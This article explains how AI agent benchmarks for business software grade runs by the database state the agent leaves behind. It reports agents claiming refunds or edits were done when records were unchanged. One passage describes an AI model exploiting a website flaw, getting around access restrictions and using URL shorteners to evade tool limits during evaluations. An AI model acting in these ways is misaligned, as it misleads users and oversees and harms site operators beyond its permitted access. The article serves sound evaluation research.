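# Scoring AI agents by the state they leave behind: designing checkable tasks for business applications

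## What it means to grade an agent by the state of the software

An AI agent is a language model that acts in software over many steps, by calling tools (functions that look up or change data) or by operating a screen the way a person would. Companies now use agents to handle refunds, technicians' appointments and customer records. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of jobs and a rule for deciding whether the agent did each one. In business applications, a common rule is to compare the data in the application after the agent finishes with the data that should be there if the job is done.

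### Work that ends in changed records

A business application is mostly a database with forms and rules on top. Customer-relationship software stores accounts, orders, invoices, support cases and marketing campaigns. Resource-planning software stores stock levels, purchase orders, suppliers' bills and expense claims. IT-service software stores employees' tickets, access rights, the approvals for those rights and laptops on loan. Each stored item is a record made up of named fields. An invoice, for example, has a number, a customer, an amount and a status.

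Records also link to one another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks in simulated companies. At the retailer, an order links to a customer, a shipping history, payments and support tickets. The companies are small. The retailer has 86 rows of data in 22 tables, and the largest company, a consulting firm, has 231 rows in 30 tables.

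When an employee asks for write access to an admin panel, an agent has to change their access from "read only" and make sure there is a matching approval and ticket. A written reply alone doesn't complete the task. Most tasks in these applications similarly require changing certain records and leaving the rest as they were. Questions are an exception, because answering one should change nothing. For these tasks, *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several business functions, checks that the database still matches its starting state, and a language model separately judges whether the run supports the expected outcome.

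### Three kinds of evidence

After a run, a grader can read the agent's final reply or the trajectory, which is the ordered log of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It can instead query the end state, meaning the records and settings in the application once the agent has stopped.

*How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Monojit Banerjee's 2026 article for Salesforce's engineering blog, describes a case where grading the reply, the trajectory or the state of the software can give different results. A customer asks for a refund, the agent replies that it has processed the refund, and the customer leaves satisfied. But the invoice is still open in the billing system because the agent never called the refund tool. A grader that reads only the reply passes this run. A grader that reads the trajectory can catch the failure if it looks for the missing call. A grader that queries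 the billing system finds the open invoice without needing a rule about which tool the agent should have used.

The trajectory can also be misleading. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which the designers tamper with the websites an agent uses. In one, Gemini-3.1-Pro submitted a return for an Amazon purchase, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and declared the job finished at step five without checking the order's status. The run failed, even though its log contains the right action followed by a success message.

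This can happen without any forgery. *GAUGE* (2026) reproduces a run from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which a shopper wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a small purple polyester v-neck. The agent reported that both modifications were complete. The simulated user, a language model playing the shopper, ended the conversation satisfied, and a panel of human raters gave the exchange 5.5 out of 7. Twelve of the agent's thirteen tool calls were correct, but the run scored zero because one pending order had not changed.

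Li and colleagues measured how many of 79,853 failed runs from twelve models would have looked complete to a cruder grader. In 84.86% of them, the agent's final message contained the end marker and no open question. In 80.88%, the agent had also made at least one call to a tool that changes data, and 67.24% met both conditions and had no explicit error in the last tool result. These stand-in graders are deliberately weak, and a careful reader of the whole log would do better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a similar share using a different method. On AppWorld, a simulated suite of personal apps, the agent signalled completion in 75.8% of failures even though the database was not in the required state, counting only agents that give an explicit signal.

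Both figures are shares of failures, but to judge how far to trust an agent's "done", a manager needs the share of "done" runs that failed. In the tampered-website tests, four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99–100% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs were failures. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs but were wrong about as often when they did (55% and 58%). The designers built these situations to trip agents up, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably lower. It would have to be much lower before a manager could rely on an agent's reply instead of checking the record.

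Grading by state can also miss false statements to the user. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox-Bench tasks, the final message doesn't affect the grade, so an agent that issues a refund and then tells the customer it was refused can still pass.

### A task and its verdict in symbols

Li and colleagues write a task as a package of five things:

x = (b₀, g, T, U, C)

Here b₀ is the initial state, meaning all the records and settings the application holds before the agent starts. The goal, g, is what the user wants, including facts the user will give only when the agent asks for them. T is the set of tools the agent can use, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. U is the set of rules a language model follows to simulate the user. C is a list of m checks, c₁ to cₘ, each a yes-or-no test that a program applies after the run and that the agent never sees.

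For each run the benchmark software loads b₀ into a fresh copy of the application and lets agent and user talk. Tool calls alter the database as they go. The agent has no direct view of that database; it sees only the user's messages and whatever the tools return, and its closing message can be no better than its reading of those. When the run stops, the software has an end state s, a trajectory ρ, and a list e of the changes the run made. Each check takes these as input and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The verdict is the product:

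V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Suppose a task calls for a $40 refund and has four checks: a refund of $40 exists against the right order, the invoice status reads "refunded", the support ticket is closed, and no other record has changed. An agent passes the first three checks but fails the fourth because it also overwrites another customer's address. Multiplying the results gives a verdict of 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging them would have given 0.75.

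Multiplying scores of one and zero is the same as joining the checks with "and", so a single zero fails the run. A score of three-quarters would describe the result poorly, because somebody at the company now has to find the overwritten address and correct it. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) applies the same rule, comparing the final database with a correct one and passing a run only when every active check passes.

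Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, also lists weighted scoring, in which the combined score has to reach a threshold, and hybrids of the two. *OfficePrism* averages the yes-or-no decisions when its judge has several statements to assess. An average keeps information about partly finished work, which a developer looking for weaknesses will want. The product shows only whether the job was done, not where a failed run went wrong.

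Multiplying the check results also means that each check must be very accurate, because errors accumulate across checks. If each of ten checks wrongly rejects 1% of correct runs, and the errors are independent, the verifier (the program that applies all the checks) will fail 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of correct runs.

### From software testing to business benchmarks

Programmers faced the same choice of evidence long before there were agents, when deciding how an automated test should judge whether code worked. xUnit Test Patterns, Gerard Meszaros's handbook of testing techniques, describes two methods in its chapters *State Verification* and *Behavior Verification*. State verification compares what the system holds after the code runs with what it should hold. Behaviour verification compares the calls the code makes to other components with the calls it should make.

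Martin Fowler's *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) applies a state test and a behaviour test to the same example, an order for 50 bottles of whisky from a warehouse that holds 50. The state test fills the order, then confirms that the order is filled and that no bottles remain. The behaviour test replaces the warehouse with a stand-in and confirms that the order first checked for 50 bottles in stock and then requested their removal. Another state test orders 51 bottles and confirms that the order stays unfilled and the stock stays at 50. Benchmark tasks whose correct outcome is unchanged data have the same form.

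Meszaros worries that behaviour verification ties tests too closely to how the code works. If a programmer rewrites the code and changes its calls, the tests break even when the result is as good as before. Fowler's example of a problem for state verification is a cache, a store of recent answers that a program keeps for speed, because the final state doesn't show whether an answer came from it. Checking only the final state can miss what an agent did, too. Confirming a customer's identity before paying a refund may leave no mark on any record, which is why some benchmarks also check the trajectory.

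For agents, though, the first worry is the more serious one. Ordinary code tends to make the same calls until someone edits it, but Banerjee notes that an agent can behave differently on two runs with identical code and prompts. A fixed list of expected calls may therefore be wrong for the next run.

Several early benchmarks for web agents used such lists anyway. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected that comparing an agent's actions with the text of a reference sequence ignores whether the actions worked and whether a different sequence would have worked as well. They built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. For tasks that change something, a small program fetches the relevant content by querying the database, calling the site's programming interface or selecting it from the page, then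 checks for the required values. For example, one task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. The program finds the newest post and checks that its address is in the "nyc" forum and that its text includes "a car in NYC".

WebArena graded partly by the final state. For questions, it graded the agent's reply, sometimes using GPT-4 to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. Its programs could also read states from the middle of a run. A later release, WebArena-Verified, changed some of these checks. It has audited tasks and reference answers, and its evaluators always give the same result for the same input. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses this release.

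From 2024 the method spread to office work. WorkArena++ set tasks in enterprise software, τ-bench combined a database with a simulated customer and a written company policy, and AppWorld tested for changes the agent should not have made. CRMArena followed with customer-relationship tasks. The 2026 benchmarks include Salesforce's CRMAgentBench, which Banerjee describes, as well as ThinkingBox-Bench, *OfficePrism* and *Agent-Diff*. *Agent-Diff* covers tasks that agents carry out through companies' programming interfaces, and its verifier uses only the list of records added, updated or deleted during the run.

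### What the approach promises

A state check passes any agent that reaches the correct end state, whatever steps it took. An agent in ThinkingBox-Bench may look things up in any order, recover from a failed call or ask the customer an extra question, and Li and colleagues discarded tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. Each task has only one correct end state, so they also left out workflows with several defensible resolutions. If a designer overlooks a good outcome, the verifier fails it. Anthropic reports that on a τ²-bench booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had planned for, but the run was scored as a failure.

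Once the checks exist, no person has to read the runs. The comparison with cruder graders used 121,680 runs, far more than any team would grade by hand. The human work comes before the runs, when Li and colleagues had reviewers inspect each task, including its starting data and its checks. People reading the conversations might not have done better anyway. *GAUGE* includes a mathematics tutoring session that a human rated 10 out of 10 even though the tutor's answer, 165, was half the correct one.

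The same end state always gets the same verdict, but the agent's behaviour varies, so the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on another. A model judge adds variation in the grading itself. Thirty ThinkingBox-Bench tasks use one anyway, because they have requirements the database cannot show, such as keeping confidential hotel information out of the reply. Li and colleagues chose not to use a model judge for the other 477 tasks, and accepted that those verdicts would not measure how the agent described its work to the user.

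## Choosing the task and fixing the starting data

To grade an agent by end state, a designer has to choose jobs that change stored data and control the data each job starts from. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates both with a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. Before the run, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. Afterwards, the list must contain the quiet-room preference, and the ticket must have the status "solved" and the resolution "modification-completed".

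### What makes a task checkable

The quiet-room request has one clear goal, so a program can check for one result. If the guest had asked for a more comfortable stay, the agent might have done well to offer an upgrade, a discount or a late check-out. The designer would then have to list every acceptable outcome in advance.

The preference also stays on the booking after the conversation ends, so the verifier can read it there. Calming an angry guest may be useful too, but it leaves no record in the booking system.

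The agent must also be able to find every fact it needs. Here the guest's first message leaves out the booking reference, so the simulated user must be able to give it when the agent asks. If the simulated user didn't know a necessary fact and no tool returned it, every agent would fail. Li and colleagues' simulated users cooperate and never change their minds, which keeps the goal fixed but makes them easier to serve than many real customers.

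The designer also has to decide how far along the job should be when the run ends. In one ThinkingBox-Bench scenario, an employee asks to join the remaining onboarding courses. The agent has to add the missing courses, but it fails if it closes the ticket instead of leaving it pending, because the employee hasn't completed the courses yet.

### Selected values and committed values

When an agent uses a graphical interface, a value can appear on the page before the application saves it. The agent might choose "refunded" from a menu and leave without pressing Save. A screenshot would show the right status, but the stored invoice would still be open. The designer has to know which action commits the change and check the stored data after that action.

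*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short tasks built around this distinction. Each one tests a single type of web control, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters. In one task, the page shows three similar small tables for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices table to late payments in euros and then click that table's Apply button. It fails if it sets both filters correctly but doesn't click Apply, or if it filters the orders table instead. Some other controls take effect immediately, so checking their current value is enough.

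Missing commits are a common reason for failure. Guan and colleagues used a program to sort 8,864 failed runs from five models by main cause, and in 11.6% the cause was a missing commit or confirmation. Among 2,752 failed runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled by a language model, the share was 20.0%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and labelling methods differ. A verifier that checked only the values on the screen would probably have passed many of these runs.

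An agent that works through tools can't forget to click Apply, but it can still leave a record as a draft in business software. A draft purchase order exists in the database, but the supplier hasn't received it. A check that looks only for a purchase order with the right product and quantity would accept the draft.

The designer also has to hide the expected values from the agent. A web page contains text that people don't see, such as labels for screen readers and attributes that programmers add for testing. An agent that reads the page's code could copy the answer if it appeared there. Guan and colleagues keep the target values inside the page's program and out of this text. They also remove test attributes as the page runs, and a scan of all 2,910 pages found none left.

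Their pages show a success banner that ends the run once the agent reaches the correct state. This is reasonable for tasks that take a person a median of two steps. In a longer task, stopping at the first correct state would pass an agent that was about to undo its own work, so the verifier should wait until the agent stops.

### Records, snapshot, reset and separate copies

Setting up the environment starts with the records. Li and colleagues wrote synthetic records instead of releasing customer transcripts or user logs. Inventing the data protects real customers and lets the designer control the details a task depends on, such as an order, a policy or a missing approval.

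Deciding how much data to invent is harder. The companies in ThinkingBox-Bench are tiny, whereas *OfficePrism* has a company of 75 employees. Each of its tasks has a database of between 4,701 and 17,126 records, depending on the business function. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a seller of computer parts with over 2,500 records, including conflicting timestamps and incomplete entries. Its order search returns at most ten results and does not warn that there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product, it received ten, reaching back only to November 18, and reported them as complete.

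That mistake could not have happened in a database with nine matching orders. Small, tidy data can therefore make an agent look more dependable than it is. But untidy data can leave a task with two defensible answers, for example if conflicting timestamps put a return both inside and outside the refund period. Mehta and colleagues have a language model grade the agent's final response against experts' criteria, so they don't need a single correct database. A designer who uses state checks has to make the data untidy without making the required result ambiguous.

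Next, the designer saves a snapshot of the complete initial state, including settings as well as records. If a refund depends on how long ago the customer bought something, the snapshot should also include a fixed date for "today", or the correct outcome will change as the benchmark ages. ThinkingBox builds each task's starting data from base records that many tasks share and a few records specific to that task.

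The benchmark software then has to restore the snapshot before every run. Otherwise, an agent could pass by doing nothing if an earlier one had already added the quiet-room preference and solved the ticket, and it could not pass if an earlier one had cancelled the booking. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) marks tasks that change data for a reset to the initial snapshot. It doesn't mark question tasks, but an agent can change a record by mistake while looking for an answer, so resetting for every run is safer.

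Runs that happen at the same time also need to be isolated from each other, because a reset does not stop one run from changing another's data. If two agents attempt the same refund in one database and one issues it, the other finds an invoice that is already refunded. It may sensibly do nothing, or it may refund the invoice again. Li and colleagues require that no two attempts share database rows, stored tool results or side effects. Otherwise the results of repeated runs depend on one another and no longer measure how reliably the agent does the task alone.

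ThinkingBox enforces this with a program that manages each run as a separate session. It starts new tool servers, loads the initial records into them and forwards only the agent's permitted calls. After the run, the benchmark collects the changed records, applies the checks and shuts the servers down, even if the run crashed. The agent cannot see the tools for loading and collecting records. Mehta and colleagues do something similar with containers, self-contained packages of software and data. During training, the model attempts each task sixteen times, each time in its own container.

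Even with identical starting data, the simulated user may word an answer differently and lead the agent down another path.

### A private copy or a live platform

A designer who hosts the application can freeze its version, query its database directly and delete everything afterwards. This is easiest with open-source software. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) runs Odoo, a widely used resource-planning system, in a separate container with a fresh database for each task. The tool servers in ThinkingBox are simpler to run, but they contain only the behaviour their designers programmed. Odoo has defaults that a task designer may not have thought about, and *Anchor* lists these among the ways a task can go wrong.

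Many companies use software that only the vendor can host. WorkArena, for example, runs on the ServiceNow platform. Testing there gives the agent the real product, with all its menus and rules. But the vendor decides when to update it, and an update can break a task or a check. The designer can also read and restore data only through the access the vendor allows, which may not cover every table. A private copy is usually better for a benchmark that should give comparable scores over several years. A small test on the vendor's platform can then show whether the scores carry over.

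Public websites are riskier still, because the designer cannot reset them and their operators have not agreed to a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool.

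Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified, and notified each agency. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

These individual cases show why a rule inside a tool is weak protection, though not how often an agent under test will do such things. The agent got past the limits with shortened addresses because it could still reach the web. If an agent submits the wrong form in a container with no outside connection, the only consequence is a failed run.

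### How designers produce the tasks

Li and colleagues made ThinkingBox-Bench in three stages. They first wrote workflow templates for situations that recur in each kind of company, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each template needed a practical goal, tools, policy constraints and an outcome that a program could verify. They then turned each template into concrete tasks by adding the starting records, the simulated user's facts and behaviour, the company's policies and the checks.

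In the last stage they ran every task and removed those with broken tools, inconsistent starting data, ambiguous goals or outcomes that no program could verify. They also removed tasks in which the conversation repeatedly failed to end. Each remaining task had to have at least one valid way to complete it.

Mo and colleagues automated much more of the work for EntWorld, which has 1,756 tasks in six business applications. They started from the database schema, the description of an application's tables and fields. They used a language model to guess each table's purpose and any links between tables that the schema didn't specify. A program then tested each guessed link with a query that joined the two tables, and discarded the link if the query returned nothing useful.

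A language model then writes task templates with blanks and a matching database query for each template. A program fills the blanks from the stored data and runs every query to confirm that it works. For tasks that change data, the program counts the affected rows and then undoes the change, so the starting data stays the same.

A working query shows that the database can return an answer or accept a change, but not that an employee could make the same change through the application's screens or would want to. Rana and Ivanov also note that most EntWorld tasks are lookups. The best agent, which Mo and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, completed 56.89% of the tasks, compared with an estimated 85% for people.

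### Deriving the whole task from one specification

A finished task has an instruction, starting data, a reference solution and a verifier, and these can be inconsistent. Suppose the instruction is to buy from the cheapest supplier, and someone later adds a minimum order to that supplier's record. If the verifier still checks for the old purchase, an agent that respects the minimum fails. Rana and Ivanov call such inconsistencies artifact drift and attribute them to writing the parts separately.

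*OfficePrism* reduces the risk by having a language model write the request, reference solution and expected response together, from the same records and rules. A program then replays the solution to check whether its calls run without errors. Calls that do can still fail to do what the request asks, so people also review the tasks. Reviewers cut the 852 candidate tasks to 574. They repaired some expected responses and removed tasks for which they could not recover a reproducible one.

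Anchor goes further and starts from a mathematical problem. A domain expert describes a workflow, and an engineer writes it as a constraint program, which consists of decisions to make, rules to obey and usually a quantity to minimise or maximise. The generator then picks values for the customers, prices, stock and deadlines. Calling these values θ and the resulting specification S(θ), the method is:

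S(θ) → (I, E, x\*, V)

A solver looks for a solution x\* that obeys every rule and proves that no better one exists. A program then generates the instruction I, the starting data E and the verifier V from the solved specification, and writes x\* into the application as the reference solution. Since all four come from the same specification, nobody has to reconcile them afterwards.

The proof of optimality also lets the verifier accept more than one answer. In an example from Rana and Ivanov, two customers each order 10 units of a product. The warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. Suppose that price is $8 and the agent buys a units from one supplier and b from the other. It has to minimise 8a + 8b while keeping a + b ≥ 15, so any split of 15 units between the suppliers is optimal.

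The minimum is 15 × $8 = $120, and sixteen splits of the 15 units reach it, from 0 and 15 to 15 and 0. A verifier that compared the database with the solver's own purchase orders would fail fifteen of them. Anchor's verifier accepts any end state that obeys the rules and costs $120. ThinkingBox-Bench could not include this job because it allows only one correct end state per task. Anchor can include it only because cost measures exactly which plan is best.

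### ERP-Bench and the distance between valid and best

Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to make ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo. In 183, the agent has to meet customers' orders at the lowest possible cost. Others reward using fewer suppliers, keeping factory capacity free or repairing a broken plan with small changes, and 24 only require a valid plan. Some rules are left out of the instruction and appear only in notes on supplier, customer and product records, where an employee would also have to look for them.

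The five models tested acted through code, a browser tool, or screenshots and mouse clicks. Across 15,000 runs, agents produced a valid plan, meaning one that met every constraint, in 25.9% and reached the best possible result in 17.4%. About two-thirds of valid plans were thus optimal, and valid plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 for optimality. Most failures were violations of explicit constraints, such as deadlines or suppliers' rules.

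These averages combine strong and weak models. Given five attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of tasks at least once when it worked through code and 38.3% when it used screenshots. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 through code. The makers of both models have since released newer ones, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

Whether the score is 25.9% or 17.4% depends on how the designer defines success. A company might accept a purchasing plan that costs a few dollars more than the minimum, but not one that delivers late. A single pass-or-fail verdict that requires the optimal plan would fail both. ERP-Bench scores constraint satisfaction and optimality separately, and gives credit for optimality only if the agent has met every constraint.

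### Hand-written or generated tasks

Generated tasks take much less human time each. Rana and Ivanov cite roughly 3,000 person-hours for the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, or about 17 hours per task. For ERP-Bench, ten experienced practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and reviews, or eight minutes per task. That figure excludes the largest part of the work, which was engineering the constraint programs and the code that connects them to Odoo. Once these were built, generating all 300 tasks took about eleven minutes.

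The 300 tasks come from only 29 workflow patterns, so an agent that misunderstands one pattern may fail about ten tasks for the same reason. The generator discarded 732 samples, 457 because the solver ran out of time. A timeout doesn't prove that a task has no solution, so the benchmark may exclude solvable tasks that were hard for the solver.

Generated tasks are easier to keep consistent than hand-written ones, because an engineer can correct a mistake once and regenerate every task it affects. But a mistake in the specification also spreads to everything generated from it. If the specification omits an approval rule, the instruction, data, solution and verifier will all omit it, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. When two people write the solution and the verifier separately, a disagreement between the two can alert them to the missing rule.

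Experts who write tasks by hand can make them more realistic by including a vague request, a contradictory record or a customer who misremembers an order. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests, and that work involving negotiation or tacit judgement doesn't fit their method. Tasks written by language models may also share habits of wording or structure. Guan and colleagues raise this concern about ComponentBench, for which GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the specifications and Claude Code built the pages.

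A designer can combine the two methods by asking experts for the workflows and rules, generating variations from them, and having people attempt the resulting tasks. For ComponentBench, a person did every task twice, and the designers corrected those that were broken or no longer matched their specification. That was practical because a task took a person 4.8 seconds on average. For ERP-Bench tasks with dozens of orders and suppliers, human testers could try only a sample, ideally with at least one task from each workflow pattern.

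## Writing checks for the required changes

A customer of an online shop bought an $80 headset and a $120 keyboard in one order and paid by credit card. She wants to keep the headset, return the keyboard and get her money back on the same card. The shop also requires a short note with every refund. A designer who turns this request into a benchmark task has to specify which database rows should differ after the run and what they should contain.

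| Table and row | Before the run | After a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| order_items, item 1 (headset, $80) | status "delivered" | status "delivered" |
| order_items, item 2 (keyboard, $120) | status "delivered" | status "returned" |
| refunds, order 5001 | no row | item 2, $120, method "card_31", note "Customer returned keyboard" |

One row changes and one is added. The verdict also depends on the headset's row staying unchanged, because an agent that refunds the whole order hasn't done what the customer asked.

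### Where the verifier reads the values

A verifier can query the database in SQL, call the application's programming interface (API), or read the page that an employee would see.

The benchmark in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) has 729 tasks in ServiceNow, the code-hosting platform GitLab and ERPNext, an open-source resource-planning system. For ServiceNow and GitLab, the verifier calls the API to check whether the expected records exist, and for ERPNext it runs SQL queries. For tasks that only require looking something up or opening a page, it extracts the answer or web address from the agent's final message and compares it with the correct one.

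The same verifier could grade agents that clicked through web pages, agents that chose from a fixed set of tools and agents that wrote commands in a terminal. Terminal agents completed 73–79% of the tasks and web agents 69–80%, depending on the model.

SQL gives the widest view because it reaches tables that no screen shows, and one query can join an order to its refunds. But vendors of hosted software rarely allow direct queries, and some results are never stored in a table. For example, when a support worker logs in as another employee to diagnose a problem, the change exists only in the browser session. The application calculates other values from stored data. GitLab, for example, ranks contributors by number of commits, so a designer who works from the stored history has to reproduce GitLab's way of counting.

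On a hosted platform, an API is often the only way for a verifier to read the application's state, and it usually keeps working when the pages are redesigned. But its results depend on the account making the request. If the verifier's account can't see closed tickets, a ticket that the agent closed looks the same as one that it deleted. The API may also return long lists in parts. The order search that gave GPT-5.2 ten of November's orders, without warning that there were more, would mislead a verifier just as easily.

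Sometimes the result exists only on the page, as when the task is to sort a list on the screen. For most other tasks, the page is the weakest source, because it can show unsaved values and a new layout can break the check. Mo and colleagues say they grade EntWorld with SQL because visual matching is ambiguous.

Reading the application's state can go wrong whichever source the designer picks. *Agent World Model* (2026), which generates synthetic applications for training agents, lists incomplete updates, failed executions and timeouts among the faults that can distort a database check. In its setup, a language model judges each run from the check results and the trajectory, and one of its four possible verdicts is "environment error". A verifier without a language model can repeat a failed query and mark the run as invalid if the query keeps failing.

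*Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers, is stricter. Its instructions for τ²-bench tasks require the generated checker to return "false" when a field is missing. This stops the checker from crashing, but a misspelled field name then looks like a failure by the agent. To reduce that risk, the instructions allow only fields that the checker's author has confirmed exist in the starting database.

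### Running the checks before the agent starts

Bechard and colleagues run the checks once on the starting data, before the agent does anything. The task should fail. If it passes, the starting data already contains the result, which in this example is a returned keyboard and a $120 refund.

The early reading also serves as a baseline. Suppose the shop had already refunded the customer $15 on the same order for a late delivery. A check that the order has exactly one refund would reject the correct run, which leaves two. The verifier should count the refunds before and after the run and require the number to rise by one. *Veritas* gives its checkers both databases, so they can make this comparison.

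*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies a stronger version of the test to a telecom company's support desk. One function causes a fault, for instance by switching on airplane mode in the customer's simulated phone, another repairs it, and an assertion states what must be true at the end, such as that the phone has service. A program combines several faults into one task and confirms that the task counts as solved after all the repairs and not before. Without that test, a phone with three faults might pass after two repairs because the assertion didn't depend on the third.

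### From screen labels to stored values

The wording of a request often differs from the value stored in the database. A customer says "the same card" and an employee sees the card's last four digits, but the refunds table stores "card_31". A check that looks for the digits would fail every run, even when the agent refunded the correct card.

The enterprise benchmark *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) has 33 kinds of task for ServiceNow, with 19,912 variants. In five of these kinds, the agent must create a record by filling in between 1 and 26 fields of a form. The verifier fetches the record the agent created and compares the stored values with the required ones. For tasks that involve filtering or sorting a list, it reads the list on the page instead.

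TinyFish, a vendor of web agents, has described how WorkArena's checking code translates between the values shown on screen and those stored in the database. A list may show the priority "High" where the database holds a numeric code. The "Caller" field shows a person's name but stores a reference to a row in the table of users. The list-filtering checks therefore look up each label in ServiceNow's description of its tables before comparing values.

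Checking an order from the company's equipment catalogue takes several comparisons. If the task is to order an iPad Pro in a certain colour and storage size, the verifier fetches the request, confirms that it contains exactly one type of item, and compares the item's description, quantity and options with the specification. According to TinyFish, Drouin and colleagues also disabled the "Add to Cart" button because different sessions share a cart, and one run's items could have ended up in another's order.

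*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) credits WorkArena with reading the application's internal state, but faults it because its remote ServiceNow instances have no snapshot to restore. Bechard and colleagues, who reused many WorkArena tasks, run ServiceNow in containers that they can reset.

Even when the visible value matches exactly, the record can be the wrong one. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak et al., 2026) describes a task in which an employee of a company called Acme has fixed a VPN fault, incident INC0000004, and wants a draft help article linked to it. Another company on the same platform has an incident with the same number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked the article to the first search result, which was the other company's incident. The run failed because the check required the internal identifier of Acme's incident, whereas a check on the visible number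 would have passed it.

Some fields also depend on each other. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on EnterpriseOps-Gym's IT-service tasks needed an explicit rule to update a ticket's priority together with its impact and urgency. A check on the priority alone would accept a ticket marked "critical" even if its impact and urgency were still "low".

A form can also show text that isn't part of the record. According to the documentation for ServiceNow's own testing tool, the tool can't validate comments or work notes on an incident form because they aren't fields of the incident record. A verifier that checks the incident record for a note will miss it even if the agent added it.

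*WorkArena++* (2024) chains simple tasks into longer workflows. TinyFish describes one in which an employee is leaving, and the agent has to find their laptop, unassign it and delete their user account. A correct run removes the link between the laptop and its owner, so the verifier can't look up the owner to find the laptop afterwards. The setup program therefore has to save the laptop's identifier before the agent starts.

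### Comparing the whole database

One way to write the verifier is to avoid choosing fields. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, require the final database to be identical to a correct one. For each task an author lists the calls that should change data. As *UniACE* (2026) explains in its adaptation of the benchmark, the software replays that list on the starting data to produce the correct end state. If s is the agent's end state and s\* is the state after the reference solution has run on the same initial state b₀, the check is:

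V = 1 if s = s\*, otherwise 0

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows either a return or an exchange on the same order, but not both. She wants whichever saves her more money, which is the return. The reference solution is a single call with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. She also wants to know what each option would save, so the agent's replies must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", but the agent can otherwise phrase them as it likes. τ-bench multiplies the result of this text check by the result of the database check.

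Replaying a solution saves the task author from having to predict every change it makes. If returning an item also raises the stock level and lowers the order total, the reference database will include those changes too. The disadvantage is that the check can miss bugs in the tools, because the agent and the reference solution use the same ones. If the return tool has a bug and never updates the stock, both databases contain the same error and the run passes.

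The comparison works only if the task has one correct end state, and Yao and colleagues spent much of their effort ensuring this. If the instructions for the simulated user don't name a payment method, the user may choose the card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the verifier will fail one of the runs. To prevent this, they ran each task with an agent, read the log, tightened the instructions and repeated the process until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with zero or very low success rates.

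Yao and colleagues say a pass is necessary for success but may not be sufficient, since an agent could violate the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. An agent that does nothing also matches the correct outcome when that outcome is an unchanged database.

The design is still in use. Barres and colleagues kept the database comparison in τ²-bench as one of several criteria a task can use. *Navital Gym* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 banking tasks that NPCI, India's national payments corporation, released for the same software. The set includes 944 synthetic customers and scores each run on the final database and on whether the agent made the required tool calls.

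### Asserting selected fields

Malay and colleagues took the opposite approach in EnterpriseOps-Gym, which has 1,150 tasks in eight areas, among them customer service, personnel and IT support. Experts write SQL queries that check only the values that matter in each task, and the agent passes only if every query succeeds. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) notes that EnterpriseOps-Gym doesn't consider the agent's tool calls or their order, or grade its reply.

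In one task, the agent has to attach a help article to a support case and email the customer a proposed solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" on any article found by automated search. The first query counts the rows that link the case to the article with that label. The second counts notifications for the case with the right type and the customer's email address. Both counts were zero for an agent that attached the correct article but labelled it "resolution" and never found the email address.

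Much of the work, like the label, comes from the policy rather than the request. A designer who reads only the user's message would check only that the article is attached. Malay and colleagues used a language model to sort their checks by purpose. On IT-service tasks, agents passed 53.7% of the checks on the user's main objective and 30.0% of those on policy. Without the policy checks, the scores would have been much higher.

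The policy can also require a change that no one asks for. In another customer-service task, the agent must set the case to "pending" when it links an article. The agent republished a retired article, linked it, created a missing support group, added an employee to it and assigned the case to her. But it left the status at "new", so it passed four of the five checks and failed the task.

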